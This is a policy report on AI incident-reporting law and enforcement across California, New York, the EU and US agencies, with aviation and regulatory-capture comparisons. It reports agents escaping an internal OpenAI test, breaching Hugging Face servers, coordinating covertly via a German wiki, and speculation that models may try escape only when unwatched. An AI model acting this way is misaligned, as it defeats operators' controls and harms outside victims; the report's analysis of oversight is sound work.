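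Other parts of SB 53 may be more useful to the state. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk of a model used internally getting around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, he could seek a penalty even though the company was not required to file an incident report.

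### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report incidents from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, and that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act instead used a test based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

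The new laws will therefore speed up reports of events already reportable in California, but will not cover most of what happened in 2026. New York is also setting up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition to include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the facts, which a report is meant to provide. They would also let regulators adjust the definition as they learn which reports are useful.

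### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, they come out as follows:

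| Result in the AI Act | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Agents ran commands on 41 servers, but Hugging Face recovered |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if agents had exposed personal data, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test |
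| Serious harm to property or the environment | Cleaning up cost time and money, probably not enough to be "serious" |

On the wording of the Act, this is a good argument that OpenAI owed no report. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines aren't binding, so OpenAI could have challenged that reading in court.

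The Act sets fixed reporting deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days only for "high-risk" AI systems, under Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that article explicitly leaves out the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models. For those models, the fixed deadlines come from a Code of Practice that companies sign voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must keep the records for at least five years.

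OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, though that incident is even harder to fit into the Act's definition. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" but would not say when the wiki report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline.

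*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests why a company might report an event that falls below the threshold. The Code states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company risks less by filing. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. These reasons apply to a company whose incident is already in the news, but they are much weaker when nobody else knows about it.

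Hennis, who runs AI Act training, also found that the Code refers to near misses in three places, although the Act never mentions them. A company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after a near miss, and it must consider near misses when it identifies risks. But it doesn't have to report them to the AI Office as incidents. The Code also lists watching public forums as a way to monitor models after release, and doing this might have led OpenAI to the wiki.

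### Europe's first enforcement test

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, though the unit responsible had only 36 people at the time, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

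The AI Office can fine a company that ignores its formal request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading reply. This makes the request stronger than the letters Casar and his colleagues sent to OpenAI, which the company answered with links to public material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that requesting information is the first of three powers the office is meant to use in sequence. The second is evaluating the model itself.

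The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies by early December, although in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as already investigating them. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

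Any case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' argument seems stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that was also involved.

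If the lawyers are right, a lab could test its most dangerous models with the safeguards off and have no obligations to the AI Office until it put a model on the market. That exemption would cover most of the serious agent incidents of 2026. The Commission's reading might require formal risk assessments for routine experiments, which would slow research, including safety research. A court could avoid both results by exempting experiments unless their effects reach other people's computers.

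### What Washington asks for

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out. Schneier asks why nobody has faced charges over the breach. Fischer and Presta suggest it is because the federal computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when models acted by themselves.

The White House task force told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately. It has since put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after it appointed him, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

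The agencies' definitions fit the incidents of 2026 far better than the state laws do. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider's malicious instructions caused the behaviour. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

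The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and so would the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service on 4 July. The agents' unauthorised internet access in late May would probably count as at least a near miss, so a company following these practices would have had reason to investigate six weeks before the breach. It would also have kept tamper-resistant logs, looked for the root cause and strengthened its controls before restarting the tests. OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the takeover.

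The practices are voluntary, however, and a company that follows them still decides whether an unauthorised action was "significant". The reporting rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Deadline | Trigger | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Officials said no |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | Not yet in force, and probably no |
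| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the Code | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (US) | Voluntary | An agent's own actions compromise its operator's controls | Yes, but published three months later |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make incident reporting mandatory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, supports the reporting rule but warns that a fall in reported escapes could mean either that models have stopped trying to escape or that they have learned to try only when nobody is watching.

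### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, observes that the public had learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the labs' own announcements, despite the reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations to state and EU lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
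2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect a company that reports from some of the consequences.
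7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Including internal use is the easiest of these to defend, because OpenAI's breach began in an internal test. Tracing agents would have helped the volunteers who found the German wiki, who could not prove whose agents had written the posts.

Reports of near misses would help officials see problems before anyone is hurt, but they could also overwhelm the office that receives them. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of suspicious episodes in September. If a lab filed 15,000 reports and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 7,500 hours, or about four years' work for one person. A workable rule would require developers to log every near miss, report the most serious ones individually and summarise the rest at intervals.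 The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, but the labs would then decide which ones officials hear about.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division by urgency. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a simple notice, then a full report once it had contained the problem. They think events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a later deadline, because few of them need an immediate police response. A later deadline may be right for the full report, but a brief early warning would have been very useful to Hugging Face, which was still looking for its attacker a week after the intrusion.

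The Code's five-year retention rule covers the records of an incident once a company has recognised it, but investigators often need logs from the weeks before anyone noticed a problem. Anthropic could not tell Australia's parliament whether customers had used Claude on government systems because it does not retain their data. Keeping all data would make such questions easier to answer, but it would also create a huge store of private conversations. A narrower rule could require labs to keep complete logs of their own tests, which contain few customer secrets, and only limited records of what agents do for customers.

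Independent investigation would change the most, and neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires it. An investigator with legal powers could have examined the safeguards and management decisions that the inquiry at OpenAI did not cover. GovAI would reserve such investigations for sufficiently serious cases, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which cases qualify.

### Candour and punishment

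A good incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Florida has already quoted OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode against the company. Arnold and Llerena add that, as long as reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

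The size of the fine affects this too. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where its strictest duties begin. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits, and that if it hid the incident and got caught, it would pay the same $20 million plus the fine. On money alone, reporting makes sense only if the chance of getting caught is higher than:

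cost of reporting ÷ cost of getting caught

With California's $1 million fine, the figure is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent. Under the AI Act, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a $300 million fine, which would lower the figure to 20 ÷ 320, or about 6 percent. A safe harbour that halved lawsuit costs for companies that reported promptly would also lower California's figure, to 10 ÷ 21, or about 48 percent.

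The lawsuit figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out reputation, employees who might talk and managers who want to do the right thing. It still suggests that a safe harbour alone is a weak incentive when the fine is small and concealment is hard to detect.

SB 53 gives companies only part of this protection. It keeps reports from the public, which reduces embarrassment, but the attorney general, who sues companies under the law, can see them. One remedy would be to bar the state from using a prompt and truthful report as evidence while letting it prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A weaker remedy would be to reduce the fine for companies that file such a report.

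Hugging Face could reconstruct most of the attack from its own records, but a small organisation might have nothing except the developer's report. A safe harbour that kept such a report out of court could leave that victim without a case, so it would be fairer to protect companies only from government penalties. Companies would then report less freely than under full immunity, but that is acceptable because victims would keep the right to compensation. A company should also lose the protection if it lied, waited too long or ignored earlier warnings.

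Badly designed reporting duties can discourage a company from looking for problems. SB 53 requires developers to summarise any assessments they make of internal risk, but it sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that under such rules a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Minimum standards for testing and monitoring would remove that incentive more directly than a safe harbour would.

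### Protection for employees

Employees can report dangers and violations that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

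These protections are strong, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. An analysis by the California Legislature lists removing contractors among the late changes to the bill, along with cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

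The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring might have qualified for SB 53's whistleblower protections if safety was part of their job and they reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. The staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker probably would not have, because moderating conversations is a different job from the safety work the law covers, and a feared school shooting would rarely reach its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law, but OpenAI may not have broken any in that case. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, who were often the first to publish what employees knew.

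The European Commission has created confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations of the AI Act, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A worried contractor could use one, but confidentiality is weaker than legal protection against an employer who works out who sent the report.

### Models that no single company watches

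All these duties depend on the developer being able to find out what its model did. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't see what people do with their copies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attack, and Z.ai, the model's developer, received no record of it. Z.ai would have been equally unaware if the attackers had been using the model. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to report users' misuse to the authorities, but they can report only the misuse they see.

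Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting duties should extend to the whole chain of companies that put a model to use. Depending on the case, these could include the cloud provider that rents out the computers, the company that builds an agent on the model, or the business that deploys it. Matias and Zhang also object to using the amount of computing in training to decide which models to cover, because the danger from an agent partly depends on how independently it works, which tools it has and where people use it. They cite June 2026 research from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

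A wider reporting duty would reach careless businesses but not criminals, who won't report their own attacks. Authorities would have to rely on victims and cloud providers to report those, and a victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone which model it used. Victims should therefore only have to describe what happened and provide the technical traces, and an agency should look for connections between reports. In California, SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only the reports from developers.

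## Aviation: manufacturers in crash investigations and in certifying their own aircraft

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents. They proposed modelling it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open a case only upon "clear triggers", investigate only the incident itself and protect certain confidential information, according to their Guardian article, which is quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

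State prosecutors can already compel evidence. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But prosecutors look for violations of the law, and an incident can have important causes that weren't illegal.

Aviation is a useful comparison because manufacturers help investigate crashes and help the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certify their own aircraft. Crash investigation has a good reputation, but certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

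### How the NTSB uses a manufacturer's experts

The NTSB has about 400 employees. According to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, they lead or support investigations of more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents. The board can't employ specialists in every aircraft and engine, so it borrows them from the companies involved, which it calls parties. A major inquiry can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to its *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

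NTSB's *The Party System* outlines the process, and the regulations in NTSB (2022) fill in the details:

1. The airline preserves the wreckage, the flight recorders and all its records, including internal memos about the accident. Until the board takes over, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people or prevent further harm.
2. The investigator in charge invites organisations whose staff or products were involved and who can supply technical experts. Only the FAA has a right to take part. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not join, and people directly involved in the accident should stay out where practicable.
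3. The experts gather facts in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Companies may not withhold anything relevant, and they must hand over the findings of their own internal reviews. The board can also copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that federal courts enforce.
4. The experts check the draft factual report and can object to it, but the NTSB investigator decides what it says.
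5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own view of the cause for publication. The board's five members then vote on the probable cause, as NTSB (2024) explains.

The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that participants sign, warns that a company can lose its place in an investigation for misconduct. That penalty matters more than the fines, which the 2022 regulations capped at $1,850. In June 2024, during the inquiry into the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the inquiry's information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing.

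A party still has an interest in the result. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB, found that the system works well under most circumstances but has inherent conflicts of interest. One safeguard is that the parties often want to blame each other. If a manufacturer's engineers play down a faulty part, the airline's engineers have reason to object. The inquiry at OpenAI had no such safeguard, because three outside researchers worked there on terms the company had largely set. Under NTSB rules, Hugging Face and Modal could have sent engineers too.

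The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts to prove their case. A broad safe harbour for AI companies might prevent people harmed by AI from doing the same.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

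The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system for near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA chose NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns.

The FAA may not use a report to NASA to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has not committed another violation in the past five years. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and people choose whether to file them, so the totals can't show how common a problem is.

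Aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with voluntary reports of near misses. AI needs a similar combination, since the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary channel has so far reached only its own six members. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on other industries to recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

The protection would have to work differently for AI, with strong safeguards against retaliation as well as confidentiality. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employers. Removing names would also protect engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, whereas a description of an unusual test at one of a handful of labs might identify the engineer.

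### How Boeing helped certify the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. The manufacturer knows the product best and the regulator has too few experts, and the case for involving AI labs is similar. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

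Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf in certifying the MAX. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a June 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

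The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its report in September 2020. Among the information it found that Boeing had kept from the FAA were these examples:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.
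- In 2013 Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and an employee who acted for the FAA agreed.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

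The inspector general also found a gap in knowledge within the FAA. Its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful in 2016, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

Boeing's employees also worked under heavy commercial pressure. The company was competing with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, so describing MCAS honestly could have been very expensive. In a 2016 internal survey cited by the committee, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

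The committee's report came from the Democratic majority's staff, but in October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure. The committee also criticised the FAA for failures unrelated to missing information. FAA managers had overruled their specialists on protecting the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

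### What the contrast supports

Boeing's engineers bring much the same knowledge to certification and to crash investigations, but they work under very different conditions:

| | NTSB investigation | Certification of the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the company's experts | The NTSB | Boeing |
| Who directs their work | An NTSB investigator | Boeing managers |
| Who reaches the conclusion | The five board members | For delegated work, Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
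| What happens if the company withholds information | It can lose its place in the inquiry | The FAA may never find out |

This supports using a company's experts while someone else controls the inquiry and its conclusions. The comparison between investigation and certification isn't perfectly fair, however, because crash investigators know that something failed and can spend a year or more finding out what. Certifiers have to find faults that haven't yet caused harm, among thousands of parts, while airlines wait for their aircraft. Part of the NTSB's advantage is hindsight, and an AI investigator modelled on it would not make testing before release any easier.

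### What Congress changed, and the next failure

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must review critical design features and the assumptions about pilots that underlie them before it delegates that work. The law also forbids managers from interfering with employees acting for the FAA, gives those employees FAA advisers, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

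The same law created an expert panel to examine how the system worked in practice. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

A month earlier, the panel had blown off the Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed it at the factory and refitted it without the bolts that held it in place. The failure was in production, which the 2020 law had done less to change. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the NTSB named the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance" as a contributing factor. Separating the investigator from the regulator makes such criticism much easier. But even the NTSB could not obtain a record of the panel's removal, because Boeing's workers had never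 made one.

### Whether the model would work for AI

Missing records could be a bigger problem in AI than in aviation, because regulators specify what an airliner's flight recorder must store, whereas each lab decides what to log. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require incident reports but don't specify what evidence developers must keep. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, calls for "forensic readiness", or designing systems beforehand so that investigators can examine them. For an agent, that would probably mean recording the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, every action it took, and any alerts from monitors.

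Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than labs may suggest. The NTSB gives a company at least ten days' notice before publishing information the company considers confidential, and listens to its objections. The board can then publish the information if it is needed to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. An investigator of AI incidents could use the same procedure, with a stricter rule for details that would help someone build a weapon or break into a system.

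Deciding what is safe to publish is hard, though. The law protects cockpit voice recordings, so for a UPS crash the NTSB published only images representing the sound. According to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), people used AI to rebuild the audio from those images, and the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files. Partial logs from an AI model might also reveal more than an investigator intended.

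AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Retraining, new data and even the response to an incident can alter a system's behaviour, according to slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2026). Keeping a secure copy of the model, its software tools and its test environment would be the equivalent of leaving the wreckage alone. The lab could then repair the version in use without destroying the evidence.

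With such a copy, investigators could do something that is impossible after a crash, which is to run the event again thousands of times. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95 percent

The method works less well when the behaviour depends on live websites, or on hundreds of agents influencing each other, as in the Hugging Face breach. It also takes a lot of computing power, which the investigator would need a legal right to use.

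AI incidents often cross borders, and aviation already has rules for investigating accidents that do. Under an international convention, the country where a crash happens is responsible for the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can take part. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the MAX investigations, and the NTSB assisted. A similar agreement for AI could have let Australia lead an inquiry into the access to its Medicare portal, with American help in getting evidence from OpenAI.

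An AI investigator modeled on the NTSB could not order repairs. Koopman stresses in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board is not a regulator and its recommendations are not binding. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB calculated that a better alert system would have given the airliner's crew a first warning 59 seconds before impact. In February 2026, the NTSB complained that the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, still fell short of its recommendations. An AI investigator would need a regulator to act on its findings, and the United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI.

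Independence from industry doesn't guarantee independence from the government. In May 2025 the Trump administration abruptly removed the NTSB's vice chair (Local 10, 2025).

The supply of experts may be the hardest part of the NTSB's party system for an AI agency to copy. The system works only if the board has enough skilled staff to lead each group and notice when a company's engineers are steering it. The NTSB is gaining some experience with AI by investigating Waymo's self-driving cars, but those are very different from agents that break into computer networks. If an AI agency relied on METR, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, METR might have to investigate an incident that its own evaluators inside a lab had failed to spot. The NTSB tries to keep people involved in an accident out of the inquiry, but an AI agency that applied the same rule strictly might have few qualified people left.

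## How AI companies helped write the rules that bind them

Boeing influenced how the FAA applied existing rules. AI companies have also helped write new ones. They know things about their systems that officials need to know, but they stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rules.

The risk of letting companies help write their own rules is usually called regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that no company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies wanted. If a lab's engineer correctly tells officials that a proposed test can't detect the danger it is meant for, her advice is legitimate even if it saves her employer money.

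This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of capture, established companies welcome strict rules because these keep newcomers out. Most of the policy experts, however, worried more about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

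*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

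| Channel | How it works | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer attention towards certain problems and solutions, such as their own safety policies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials through private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release favourable examples | 9 |
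| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

The counts show which channels the experts considered important, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a rule. Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the results don't include those companies' views. Even so, most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though there was little policy to capture in early 2024.

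Newer studies are larger, but they don't measure capture either. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how far capture extends. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that companies gain control by submitting more technical material than officials can assess, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

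That is mildly reassuring about public comments, but a company can describe its internal tests without citing anything, and private meetings leave no comments to analyse.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Signing is voluntary but gives companies more legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment. The Commission published the final text in July 2025.

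The companies had better access to the people who wrote the Code, though they did not write it themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives model providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. The European Commission invited providers, as the Code's "main addressees", to special workshops with the experts in charge.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes how other participants fared. They could not attend the providers' workshops, and sources said they never received the minutes that organisers had promised. In the large meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the organisers should answer. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third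 draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission privately in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Model developers were outnumbered by other organisations, but a company with a large policy team and direct access to the drafters doesn't need many allies on a video call where participants are muted to influence the text.

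The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over what the drafters noticed. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. The groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

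Corporate Europe Observatory found that these provisions had become weaker by the third draft, in March 2025:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk to consider in certain circumstances |
| Copyright in other companies' datasets | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
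| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

In confidential papers to EU member states, Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. This suggests that they coordinated, or copied from a common source such as a trade association. It is weaker evidence that their papers caused the change, because the papers went to governments, while experts were drafting the Code.

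The companies also had a reasonable legal argument, since the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and even a fairly simple model can discriminate. But the Act includes harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening it (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). The final Code doesn't include discrimination among the four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

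In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz (a former director at the Commission) and Oueslati (2025) write that in the last weeks of drafting, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. They argue that some officials had come to judge the Code by how many big companies signed it, which let the companies bargain with their signatures. The Commission could have given the Code legal force without those signatures.

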